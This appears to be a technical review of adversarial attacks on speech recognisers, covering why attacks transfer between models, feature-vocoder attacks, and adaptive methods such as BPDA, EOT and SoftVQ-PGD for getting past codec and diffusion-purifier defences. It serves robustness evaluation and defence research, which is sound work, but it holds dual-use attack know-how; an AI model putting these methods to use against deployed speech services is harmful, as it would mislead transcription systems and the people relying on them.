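The proposed explanation starts with the number of possible outputs. An attack on a ten-class image classifier has to reach one of ten labels, while an attack on a speech recogniser has to reach one of about 10²⁶ sequences if the output is five English words long. Producing one exact sequence depends on many details of the surrogate's features, and the attack transfers only if the target shares most of them.

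Two small experiments support the link between precision and transfer. On images, Olivier and colleagues specified the classifier's top k labels in order instead of only the first. As k rose, the attack still succeeded on the surrogate more than 95% of the time, but transfer fell from above 30% towards the 10% expected by chance. On speech, they trained five small recognisers that differed only in their random seed and tried to add the word "But" to the start of each transcript. The attack transferred 18% of the time.

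*TransAudio* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern for attacks on single words in Mandarin recordings. The transferred examples removed a chosen word from the transcript in 87% of cases but replaced it with another chosen word in only 23%, even though the noise used for replacement was as loud as the speech. A replacement requires one particular word, while any output other than the original word counts as a removal.

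Pretraining could help the examples transfer because training on transcription alone leaves much of a model's representation undetermined. Speech is redundant, and people can follow it with most frequencies filtered out, so two recognisers can learn to rely on different cues. A network trained to predict hidden stretches of speech has to use as many cues as possible, so two such networks should have more in common. Olivier and colleagues hypothesise this but did not measure the overlap.

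### Using a representation to guide waveform noise

An attacker can use such shared features without generating new speech. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, kept the ordinary form x + δ and added a term to the loss:

L = L_adv(x + δ) + β · [1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(xₜ))]

L_adv is the loss of an existing attack on the surrogate, DeepSpeech2. E is a layer of a self-supervised encoder, xₜ is a recording of the attacker's sentence, and β is the weight of the new term. The encoder only influences the direction of the noise, and the method uses no vocoder.

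The table shows how this affected two attacks on 200 LibriSpeech recordings. FAAG is a faster attack related to Carlini and Wagner's. The first three columns give the percentage of recordings for which at least half the characters were wrong.

| Attack | Alibaba | iFlytek | Whisper-large-v3 | SNR | NISQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 12.5% | 26.0% | 29.5% | 8.8 dB | 1.71 |
| with the representation term | 38.5% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 8.8 dB | 1.72 |
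| FAAG | 5.0% | 20.5% | 10.5% | 15.0 dB | 2.71 |
| with the representation term | 27.5% | 41.0% | 42.0% | 13.1 dB | 1.92 |

The added term left the noise level and predicted quality of Carlini and Wagner's attack unchanged, so neither confounds that comparison. With FAAG, the noise became louder and the quality score fell by 0.8, which probably accounts for some of the gain. All of this audio is much lower in quality than clean speech.

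WavLM's features helped more than those of HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0, and features from deeper layers helped less. Jin and colleagues infer that low-level acoustic patterns are similar across recognisers, while deeper layers depend more on how each model was trained. A simpler possibility is that the noise contains a faint copy of another sentence, since the new term makes the recording resemble xₜ acoustically. Without human transcripts, we can't tell how much of the original a person would still understand.

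In *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, a study of detectors for AI-generated singing, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a related account of why transfer fails. They argue that an attack follows the direction that most quickly changes the surrogate's classification. The surrogate learned that direction during fine-tuning, and other detectors may not share it. The researchers' alternative also adds noise to the waveform. It first steps away from the direct path, then moves towards the features of an untuned encoder and away from those of the fine-tuned detector.

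Across 24 combinations of encoder and detector, the attack fooled the detector 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the best older attack. But the detour contributed little in the ablation, where the success rate was 86.7% with it, 85.7% without it and 75.2% with a random detour. The choice of what to optimise therefore seems to matter more than the shape of the path, and the evidence for surrogate-specific directions is weaker than the 89% success rate suggests.

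### Perturbing the representation itself

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a theoretical reason to expect attacks on representations to transfer badly. They consider a model f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation and w is a list of weights. A second model computes the same function using the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. A change to the input x therefore affects both outputs equally, but adding δ to each model's representation changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ.

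If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best δ for the first model has no effect on the second on average. The typical effect, in either direction, is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first model, or 2.5% for H = 1,024, the size of a WavLM vector. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Noise added to the images transferred between classifiers, but noise added inside the networks mostly did not, except occasionally at the first layer.

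This result does not count against the feature-vocoder attack, because the target never receives δ. The vocoder turns E(x) + δ into a waveform, and every recogniser receives that waveform. The attack searches in a representation, but in Gupta and colleagues' terms it is an attack on the input. The theorem therefore allows transfer, but it does not predict how much to expect between recognisers that compute different functions.

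### From Whisper-small to other recognisers

Liao and colleagues computed their English examples on Whisper-small and played the same files to other undefended recognisers.

| Recogniser | Relation to the surrogate | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | the surrogate itself | 75.4% |
| Whisper-large | same design and developer, much larger | 53.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | different input, training and output | 42.1% |
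| HuBERT with CTC | different input, training and output | 39.8% |

The waveform attacks often left the two CTC recognisers close to their normal error rate. On Whisper-small, the surrogate, VMI-FGSM caused slightly more errors than the feature-vocoder attack, so strength on the surrogate cannot explain why the waveform attacks transferred less well. Liao and colleagues report that their attack leads the strongest waveform attack by 26.6 points on average, but do not say which models and defences the average covers.

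Other work also suggests that adversarial waveform noise transfers poorly between Whisper and the CTC recognisers. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, trained a network to generate noise for the next three seconds of speech, based on the audio so far and a language model's prediction of the coming words. At an SNR of 20 decibels, the noise raised the WER of the wav2vec 2.0 recogniser used in training from 2% to 35.6%, and HuBERT's to 19.1%. Whisper-small's WER stayed within about 1.5 points of its normal 4%. White noise of the same strength changed the wav2vec 2.0 recogniser's WER by at most 0.2 points.

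Xie and colleagues attribute Whisper's resistance to its decoder, which can use context to correct damaged sounds, and to its varied training data and spectrogram input. They tested transfer in the opposite direction from Liao and colleagues, using noise generated before the words were spoken, which is likely to be less precise than noise computed for a finished recording. Their test therefore shows a barrier for one kind of noise, not for all waveform attacks.

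They also found wav2vec 2.0 to be the better surrogate and suggest that its training task produces more general features. Earlier experiments favoured HuBERT. It was the best surrogate in Olivier and colleagues' comparison, and in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, noise computed on HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's WER to 5.5%, while noise computed on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's to only 1.9%. Which model is the better surrogate seems to depend on the attack.

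### Three explanations

Liao and colleagues attribute transfer to phonetic information that recognisers share. On this view, a waveform attack exploits quirks of the surrogate's gradients, while perturbing WavLM's features alters properties of speech that every recogniser has to represent. The results for pretrained models fit the idea that shared features help. The results in *TransferBreaker* fit it too. Waveform attacks on a public model still transferred after up to 1,000 hours of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models keep most of the public model's features.

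The results across targets fit less well with the idea that shared self-supervised features explain the transfer. If they were the main reason, HuBERT should be among the most vulnerable targets, because WavLM was trained by HuBERT's method. But HuBERT had the lowest WER of the three, and Whisper-large, which has no self-supervised pretraining, had the highest. Similarity to the surrogate seems to matter more than similarity to the encoder. Whisper-large's WER may also be higher because one wrong token can lead to further errors, which does not happen with CTC. WavLM's features are not essential for transfer, since AudioShield perturbs the latents of a speech synthesiser and its examples transferred from DeepSpeech2 to four commercial services.

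A second explanation is that the perturbation changes real phonetic cues, as Choi and colleagues' feature shifts did. Recognisers trained on human speech all depend on such cues, so they could all fail on the same audio even if their internal features had nothing in common.

The low human WER does not rule this out, because the volunteers heard whole sentences and could use context. A better test would be to cut single words out of the adversarial recordings and ask listeners whether they hear "bat" or "mat". If they often chose the wrong word, the recognisers would be responding to a change in the sound that people also hear, and failing to use context as people do. If listeners were nearly always right, the recognisers would be relying on something that people ignore.

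The third explanation is that resynthesis allows a much larger change than a waveform budget of 0.02. Jin and colleagues' baseline was Carlini and Wagner's attack at 8.8 decibels, computed on DeepSpeech2 without the representation term. It gave Whisper-large-v3 a WER of 51%, close to the 53% that the feature-vocoder attack caused on Whisper-large. Waveform noise can therefore transfer between very different recognisers if it is loud enough, although its NISQA score was 1.7 instead of 3.5.

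Size alone is unlikely to explain the transfer, since resynthesis without the attack loss caused few errors on Whisper-small, but Liao and colleagues do not report that control for the other recognisers. A CTC model trained on natural audiobook recordings might be less robust to vocoder artefacts, in which case part of its 40% or so would not be due to the attack.

### Controls that would separate them

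| Control | What it would isolate | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Vocoder copies without an attack, on every target | errors caused by resynthesis | 6.6% WER, on Whisper-small only |
| Random δ of equal size, with the same vocoder | the size of the change, as opposed to its direction | not reported by Liao and colleagues |
| The same search on a spectrogram instead of WavLM features | the contribution of self-supervised features | not reported by Liao and colleagues |
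| Single words played to listeners | changes to real phonetic cues | human transcripts of whole sentences |

If the random control used independent random numbers, the features would jump from frame to frame, which the attack's jitter penalty discourages, so the result might sound worse for that reason alone. A fairer control would take the δ computed for one recording, rescale it and add it to the features of another. This would keep its size and smoothness but remove its connection to the words.

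Wu and colleagues ran a comparable control for waveform noise. Gaussian noise changed wav2vec 2.0's features by about 30%, apparently measured relative to the features' size, but the WER was only 0.5%. Noise computed on HuBERT changed them by 58% and gave the 5.5% WER mentioned above. So a shift of 30%, three times as large as ρ = 0.1, can be almost harmless. But that shift came from ordinary noise, which recognisers learn to tolerate, and a random δ passed through a vocoder could produce sounds absent from their training data.

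The random control would also take little compute, because it needs no search, only one pass through the vocoder and each recogniser. If the WER stayed near 7% on Whisper-large, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, the size of the change could not explain the transfer. If it rose to 30% on the two CTC models, most of their errors under the attack would come from fragility to unusual vocoder speech, and few from the attack's search on Whisper-small.

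## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Liao and colleagues did not account for a defence in any of their attacks. A real attacker may know that a service filters or purifies its input, and can search for audio that still causes errors after that processing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls such an attack adaptive. The attacker designs it after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence, and is limited only by the threat model. A threat model defines what the attacker knows and may change, for example full access to the model and a change of at most 0.002 per sample.

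### Masked gradients

A defence can defeat PGD without making the model any safer. PGD relies on the gradient, and some defences include a step that has no useful gradient. For example, one of WaveGuard's transformations rounds audio samples to 6 bits. Rounding maps every value within a small range to the same level, so a tiny change to the input usually does not change the output, and the computed gradient is zero. Damaging perturbations still exist within the budget, but PGD cannot find them. This effect is called gradient masking.

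Randomness in the defence can also mask gradients, as can long chains of repeated computation that make gradients shrink to nothing or explode. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within each defence's own threat model.

Their main tool replaces a blocked gradient with a usable one. Suppose a defence g processes the input before the model f. The attacker runs g normally in the forward direction, but calculates the gradient as if g had left the input unchanged:

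∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

This is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It is reasonable when g(x) is close to x, which is the aim of most preprocessing. If the two differ too much, the attacker can train a network to imitate g and use that network's gradient instead.

A second tool, expectation over transformation (EOT), deals with randomness. If the defence makes a random choice r each time, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws:

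∇ₓ E[L(f(gᵣ(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(gᵣᵢ(x)), y), summed over n draws r₁, …, rₙ

One of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, and considered an attack that accounted for many more of the random choices computationally impossible. An attack using expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced accuracy to 0%.

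Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of masked gradients:

- An attack with a single gradient step works better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

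These signs are useful warnings, but their absence proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases of masking.

### Why one adaptive attack is not enough

By 2020, nearly every paper on a new defence included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these defences and got past all of them with existing tools. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

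Some evaluations stopped the attack too early. One defence combined several image classifiers and reported 48% accuracy under attacks of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy to 26% by tripling the step size and to 10% by running 250 steps. Restarts and a different kind of attack brought it to 0%.

Another defence took a majority vote among three networks that store numbers at different precisions. The "PVP Vote" in Liao and colleagues' comparison may use a similar idea. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities. Accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 13.5% in the original test, which used a perturbation budget three times as large.

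The only speech defence among the thirteen was the detector that compares the transcript of a recording's opening with the start of the full transcript. Its developers' adaptive attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation, one of the five signs. Tramèr and colleagues optimised the full transcript and the transcripts of three different openings together, and succeeded every time. The median peak of the perturbation rose only from 41 to 46 on the 16-bit scale, an increase of 1 decibel.

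No single attack method worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A defence that withstands one adaptive attack may therefore fail against a different one.

### Neural codecs in front of a recogniser

In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) show how much the choice of adaptive attack matters for speech. They passed recordings through a neural codec before recognition, hoping compression would remove the perturbation. They tested three codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) with two recognisers (Whisper Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base).

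All three codecs use residual vector quantisation. The encoder's output r₁ goes through a series of codebooks, each of which approximates what the previous ones left over:

qₖ = the entry of codebook k nearest to rₖ, and rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ

The decoder receives the sum q₁ + … + q_N. For example, if the value to encode is 0.4 and the first codebook contains 0 and 1, the nearest entry is 0, which leaves 0.4. If the second codebook contains −0.3 and 0.3, it adds 0.3, so the decoder receives 0.3 instead of 0.4. More codebooks give a closer copy of the speech, and possibly of the perturbation too. Prescott and colleagues varied N from 2 to 32.

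As a control, they first took 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings scaled to a peak of 1 and added uniform random noise of at most 0.001 per sample, which is 60 decibels below the peak. Whisper's WER stayed at 5.2%. PGD with the same limit raised it to 38.5%, and the two kinds of audio had similar quality scores. At a limit of 0.02, WER was 6.1% with random noise and 95.5% with PGD. Almost all of the damage therefore came from the direction of the perturbation, not its size.

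The table gives word error rates under two attacks. The first is PGD computed without the codec. The second is an adaptive attack with five times the budget, which uses BPDA and averages over eight slightly noisy copies of the input. The last two rows, MP3 and Opus, are ordinary compression.

| Defence | Whisper: PGD, 0.001 | Whisper: BPDA, 0.005 | wav2vec 2.0: PGD, 0.001 | wav2vec 2.0: BPDA, 0.005 |
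|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 7.1% | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 7.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 7.0% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% | 17.5% | 21.5% |

Without a defence, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 10.1% under PGD at 0.001, so MP3 and Opus increased the error rate in that case. The neural codecs helped both recognisers at similar or lower bitrates.

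The Whisper results for the neural codecs are suspicious because an attacker who knew the codec and could make changes five times as large caused fewer errors than one who knew nothing about it. The adaptive attack used only 500 of the 1,000 recordings, but the confidence intervals do not overlap for any of the three codecs. Two of the five warning signs are present, and Prescott and colleagues also found that BPDA barely changed the loss it was supposed to raise.

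They therefore built a better substitute for the quantiser. Instead of picking the nearest codebook entry eⱼ, their attack takes a weighted average of all entries while it computes the gradient:

wⱼ = exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖²/τ) / Σᵢ exp(−‖r − eᵢ‖²/τ)

In the example, the value 0.4 lies between entries 0 and 1. The real quantiser returns 0, and still does if the value rises to 0.41. The weighted average is 0.45 at τ = 1 and 0.12 at τ = 0.1. It rises with the value, so the gradient points towards the boundary where the quantiser switches to 1. The attack, SoftVQ-PGD, lowers τ from about 1 to 0.1 as it runs, which brings the average closer to the real quantiser's output. Prescott and colleagues always measured the final error rate with the real codec.

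SoftVQ-PGD generally caused the most errors of the three attacks at a budget of 0.005. Prescott and colleagues give these error rates only as curves. Under ordinary PGD, a moderate number of codebooks often worked best, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the perturbation. This advantage largely disappeared under SoftVQ-PGD. WER often fell or levelled off as codebooks were added, although DAC with Whisper was an exception. Someone who chose six codebooks based on the ordinary PGD results would therefore have tuned the defence to an attacker who doesn't know about it.

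The comparison does not show that the quantiser alone caused BPDA to fail, because BPDA treated the entire codec as if it left the audio unchanged, while SoftVQ-PGD also passed the gradient through the real encoder and decoder. An attack that passed the gradient through the real encoder and decoder but skipped the quantiser would separate the quantiser's effect from theirs. CodecAttack skipped Opus in the same way that BPDA skipped the codec, so its low success rates at low bitrates may also understate what an attack could achieve.

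SoftVQ-PGD is not the worst case either. Prescott and colleagues used one schedule for τ throughout instead of tuning it for each codec, and they ran no restarts. They also tested only untargeted attacks with a limit on each sample.

### Compression that resists attack

Better attacks don't always remove a defence's advantage. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) attacks image classifiers that first compress and rebuild each image with a neural network. The paper focuses on realism, which is how closely the rebuilt images as a group resemble real photographs, not how closely each one matches its original. A realistic model fills in plausible detail, such as leaves on a tree, to replace what compression discarded.

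One model, CRDR, has a setting for realism. Under an attack with ten PGD steps and a budget of 4/255 per pixel, the classifier was 36.1% accurate when defended by the realistic version and 16.2% when defended by the other. With 400 steps, accuracy fell to 19.2% and 7.7%. Most of that decline came in the first 100 steps, so further steps would probably change little. Part of the gap between the versions arises because the classifier was also more accurate on unattacked images with the realistic version, at 62.0% against 46.1%. But after 400 steps it still kept 31% of that accuracy with the realistic version, and only 17% with the other.

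Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the difference. With a larger budget of 16/255, both versions fell below 2%, as they should if the gradients work. At 4/255, attacks that used a network trained to imitate CRDR were also weaker than attacks that used the real gradients.

Hyperprior, another model in the same tests, is an example of masking. PGD through the model left accuracy at 78.8%, the same as without an attack, and replacing the gradient with random numbers made almost no difference. An attack that ignored the compression lowered accuracy to 48.8%, and one that used the gradient of an imitation network lowered it to 1.0%.

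Speech codecs and vocoders might gain a similar advantage from realism, but none of these tests measured this. Räber and colleagues also limited the attacker to small changes to each pixel, and they suggest future work on attacks that change the meaningful features compression preserves. The feature-vocoder attack does something close to this for speech.

### Diffusion purifiers

Purification with a diffusion model is harder to test because the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps, which can take more memory than a computer has. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compared three ways to compute this gradient for DiffPure, the image purifier that inspired AudioPure. Treating the purifier as the identity function left the classifier with 81.5% accuracy under attack. The adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation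 backwards, left 74.4%. Lee and Kim's method, which computes the gradient directly through an approximation of the purifier with fewer denoising steps, left 46.8%. For another purifier, GDMP, accuracy was 75.6% with the identity function and 24.1% with the direct gradient.

A different attack, *DiffAttack* (2023), similarly lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 70.6% to 46.9%. Standard attack suites can miss this weakness. AutoAttack, commonly used to test adversarially trained image classifiers, left DiffPure's accuracy at 63.6%. Lee and Kim then proposed a stronger purifier, but tested it only with attacks that had worked on the older ones. Räber and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to about 20% in a small test with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

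*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why the identity is a poor substitute here. Blurring and JPEG compression leave a clean image nearly unchanged, but a diffusion purifier alters it substantially. For audio, the substitution depends on how closely the output waveform matches the input, not on how similar they sound. In Prescott and colleagues' tests, BPDA worked better against MP3 than against the neural codecs, even though MP3 sounded further from the original.

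These results cast doubt on AudioPure's accuracy of 84% on spoken digits. Wu and colleagues tested it adaptively with up to 150 PGD steps, and found that accuracy changed little after 70 and that averaging over more random draws barely helped the attacker. But they computed the gradients with the adjoint method, even though AudioPure normally runs only three denoising steps, few enough to compute the gradient directly. The adjoint method may be more accurate over three steps than over many, so the true accuracy could be close to 84% or well below it.

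Diffusion purifiers may also defend mainly through randomness and do little to remove perturbations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reached this conclusion by testing them against an attacker who knows the purifiers' random numbers as well as their design. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that plain noise protected speaker verification about as well as AudioPure did.

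### Two different gaps

A robustness test can miss a weakness because the attacker ignores the defence, or because the search covers only one kind of change. Fixing one problem does not fix the other. Even a perfect adaptive attack searches only the changes its threat model allows. An attack in another space may find errors outside that threat model without using knowledge of the defence, as the feature-vocoder attack did.

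| | Small change to each sample or pixel | Other kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker ignores the defence | ordinary PGD | feature-vocoder attack |
| Attacker uses the defence | SoftVQ-PGD | DiffBreak (images); CodecAttack (compression by Opus) |

DiffBreak takes the purifier into account as it searches for slowly varying changes to an image, which it limits by perceived similarity instead of a norm. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy, though on only 64 images in each of three trials. *TARO*'s own purifier kept considerably higher accuracy under the attack.

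Athalye and colleagues had found an early case of the second gap in Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the nearest image that a generator G can produce. They found adversarial examples among the images G can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unaltered. In practice, the search for the nearest image was imprecise and altered them, so the final attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Any purifier that moves audio towards natural speech could have the same weakness against the feature-vocoder attack.

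An adaptive version of the feature-vocoder attack would include the defence gᵣ in the search:

maximise over δ the average over r of L(f(gᵣ(V(E(x) + δ))), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ‖E(x)‖

Liao and colleagues do not report a test against an attacker who knows the defence. Such an attacker could always use the perturbation computed without the defence, so the reported error rates are a minimum for what this kind of attack can do with the same budget.

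### What a robustness report should contain

Most of the requirements for a reliable report follow from ways the tests above could give misleading results. The table compares the two most relevant studies of recognisers with these requirements.

| Content | Mistake it prevents | Liao and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in several spaces | taking resistance to added noise for resistance in general | waveform, prefix and features | waveform only |
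| Resynthesised speech without an attack, on every defended model | blaming the attack for errors that the vocoder causes | undefended Whisper-small only | not needed, as the attacks use no vocoder |
| Random change of the same size, in the same space | confusing the size of a change with its direction | none | uniform noise at every budget |
| Listener transcripts | counting a word that really changed as a recognition error | ten listeners, apparently English only | none; automatic quality scores |
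| Adaptive versions of each attack | mistaking masked gradients for robustness | none | two |
| Budgets for attacks and for any adversarial training | comparing defences trained for different attacks | attack budgets only | attack budgets; no training involved |

The two controls matter more when the model is defended, because the defence can interact with the vocoder. For example, if AudioPure raised the WER on resynthesised speech from 6.6% to 20%, less of the 70.9% that Liao and colleagues measured would be due to the attack. Listeners should also transcribe the clean and resynthesised recordings.

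The number of optimisation steps is also part of the budget. Räber and colleagues' realistic model lost almost half of its apparent robustness between 10 and 400 steps. Liao and colleagues ran every iterative attack for 50 steps. A report should show that more steps no longer raise the error rate. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence should get no credit for slowing the attacker down, since an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one still succeeds.

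They also recommend choosing the most damaging attack separately for each input. For a recogniser, this gives

worst-case WER = average over recordings x of [ maxₐ WER(f(a(x)), y) ]

where a runs over all the attacks tested. Suppose one attack ruins half of the recordings completely and another ruins the other half. Each has an average WER of 50%, but an attacker who can use either achieves 100%. Behind WaveGuard, the feature-vocoder attack and VMI-FGSM had similar averages on English, 57.0% and 55.4%. The worst case over the two could lie anywhere between 57.0% and 112.4%, depending on whether they harm the same recordings. The figure can only rise as a tester adds attacks, so it is comparable only between reports that use the same set.

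### Current benchmarks

The broadest public benchmark is *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), which has 114 scenarios covering noise, other distortions and different kinds of speech. Its adversarial part is narrow. According to *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (2024), it includes untargeted PGD but not, for instance, Qin and colleagues' masked attack. That paper added the masked attack separately, on only ten recordings because of the computation required.

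The benchmark also adjusts the increase in WER for audio quality, using DNSMOS or PESQ, so that errors on clean-sounding audio count more. This would suit feature-vocoder examples, which score nearly as well as clean speech on DNSMOS. It could also give too much weight to audio whose quality a predictor overrates.

Testing with PGD alone can rank recognisers' robustness in the wrong order. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) tested seven recognisers against several attacks. Transformer models resisted PGD better than models built on LSTMs, an older kind of network, but Carlini and Wagner's attack reversed that ranking. It produced the chosen sentence every time on the Transformer models, with noise 37 to 40 decibels below the speech. On the two LSTM models, it succeeded on only 66% and 91% of recordings, with much louder noise. Olivier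 and Raj released their attacks as a software package so that others could run the same set on new models.

*Back to Basics* (2026) presents WildASR, a benchmark built entirely from real human speech with controlled alterations, and argues that real speech is critical for a valid test of robustness. Feature-vocoder examples would not meet that standard, because a network generates the entire waveform. Including unperturbed vocoder copies as a control would answer much of this objection.

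Benchmark developers could fill the second gap with fairly little work. They could compute feature-vocoder examples once on a public surrogate, store them with their unperturbed copies and listener transcripts, and run the same files through every recogniser. Adaptive attacks cannot be reused this way, because each new defence requires a new search and, if Tramèr and colleagues are right, a person to design it.

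## How defences could adapt

Developers could train recognisers on feature-vocoder adversarial examples, reject speech that shows traces of a vocoder, clean the features before recognition, compare the outputs of several recognisers, or add noise to the features to obtain a provable guarantee of robustness. Liao and colleagues tested none of these. The evidence for them comes from research on images, waveform noise and fake-speech detection, and from AudioShield.

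### Training on resynthesised speech

Adversarial training could keep its usual form and move the inner search into the features:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(V(E(x) + δ)), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ‖E(x)‖ ]

The computation needed looks manageable for fine-tuning. Liao and colleagues needed about ten seconds of GPU time per recording, and LibriSpeech's 100-hour training set has 28,539 recordings, so attacking each one once would take about 79 GPU-hours. The true figure is probably higher, because the GPU time was measured on test recordings, which average 7.4 seconds, while the training recordings average 12.7. One pass would take about 136 GPU-hours if all the work grew in proportion to recording length, but Whisper pads every recording to 30 seconds, so only the vocoder's share grows.

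Adversarial training usually needs several passes over the data, with new examples each time, so four passes would take roughly 320 to 540 GPU-hours. Running ten steps per recording instead of 50 would cut that to a fifth, but the resulting examples might be weak. At 50 steps per recording, a single pass over the 680,000 hours of audio used to train Whisper would take more than half a million GPU-hours.

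A developer could also compute the adversarial examples for training once, on a model that never changes. *TransferBreaker* tests training of this kind on waveform noise. Its method always attacks the public base model, whereas standard adversarial training attacks the current model at every update. Under noise computed on the base model, Whisper-medium had a WER of 22.4% in Polish with this method and 44.0% with standard adversarial training. But the WER was 57.6% when the attacker trained a surrogate with the same defence and computed the noise on that surrogate.

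The full *TransferBreaker* method also trains on noise computed from the gradients of both models, and adds a penalty:

‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖² / d

Here h is the internal representation of the model in training, h₀ is that of the base model, and d is the number of values compared. The full method lowered the WER against the informed attacker to 44.1% and raised the other figure only to 24.2%. The penalty could suit vocoder output because it compares representations instead of waveform samples, so the recogniser need not be penalised for harmless phase differences.

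There appears to be no published test of adversarial training on feature-vocoder examples. The closest precedent is an image study, *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Lin, Lau and colleagues replaced 76,680 photographs with close copies from an image generator, StyleGAN, so that every image had an exact latent code. They then trained classifiers on attacks that changed the pixels, attacks that changed the latent code, or both. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on ten classes under 50-step attacks.

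| Training | No attack | Attack on pixels | Attack on latent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| On pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| On latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| On both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Training on only pixel attacks or only latent attacks gave little protection against the other kind, much as waveform training did little against the feature-vocoder attack. Training on both kept nearly all of the protection against pixel attacks and most of the protection against latent ones, and it improved accuracy on unattacked images. It also helped against changes not included in training. For example, accuracy under an artificial-fog attack was 32%, up from 20% with pixel training alone.

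Even so, the best classifier trained on both kinds of attack got about four in five images wrong under the latent attack. The attacker also used the same generator as the defender. A recogniser trained on adversarial speech made with WavLM and HiFi-GAN might learn to handle that speech but still fail on speech from VITS or EnCodec, so a fair test would exclude at least one generator from training.

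Speech poses a further problem because a feature perturbation can change the words. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), an early proposal to train image classifiers on attacks in a generator's latent space, warns that an overly powerful attacker could make the classifier "overly defensive" and less robust on real images. If δ changes "fifteen" so that any listener hears "fifty", the training label is still "fifteen", so training would teach the recogniser to ignore the audio and guess from context.

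As the recogniser learns to handle subtle changes, perturbations become more likely to alter the actual speech sounds, since that may be the most effective way left to raise the loss. The volunteers' WER of 5.47% at ρ = 0.1 is reassuring only for examples computed on an undefended Whisper-small. A developer would need new human transcripts of examples computed on the hardened model, and would have to lower ρ if listeners began to hear different words.

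### Detecting a vocoder's traces

A service could refuse recordings that seem to come from a vocoder, or mark their transcripts as unreliable. Researchers train detectors by passing real speech through vocoders and teaching a network to tell the copies from the originals. *AI-Synthesized Voice Detection Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts* (2023) presents a dataset for this purpose, with 13,201 real clips and six vocoder copies of each. All six vocoders received the same spectrogram of a clip, so differences between the copies must come from the vocoders.

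Such traces can be easy to find. *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment on three neural codecs that left strong traces at high frequencies. A simple logistic regression on those frequencies detected the traces about as well as deep networks did, but both approaches failed on data unlike the training set. Another detector in the review rarely recognised speech from vocoders absent from its training data. The feature-vocoder attack also penalises energy above 6,000 Hz, which might weaken some of the traces detectors rely on.

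Cuccovillo and colleagues' main criticism is that many detectors of fake speech detect neural processing, whether or not the speech is fake. This would help catch feature-vocoder examples, which are real speech passed through a vocoder. But a growing share of ordinary speech has also passed through a neural network. Some calling software compresses speech with neural codecs, and noise suppression often uses a neural network.

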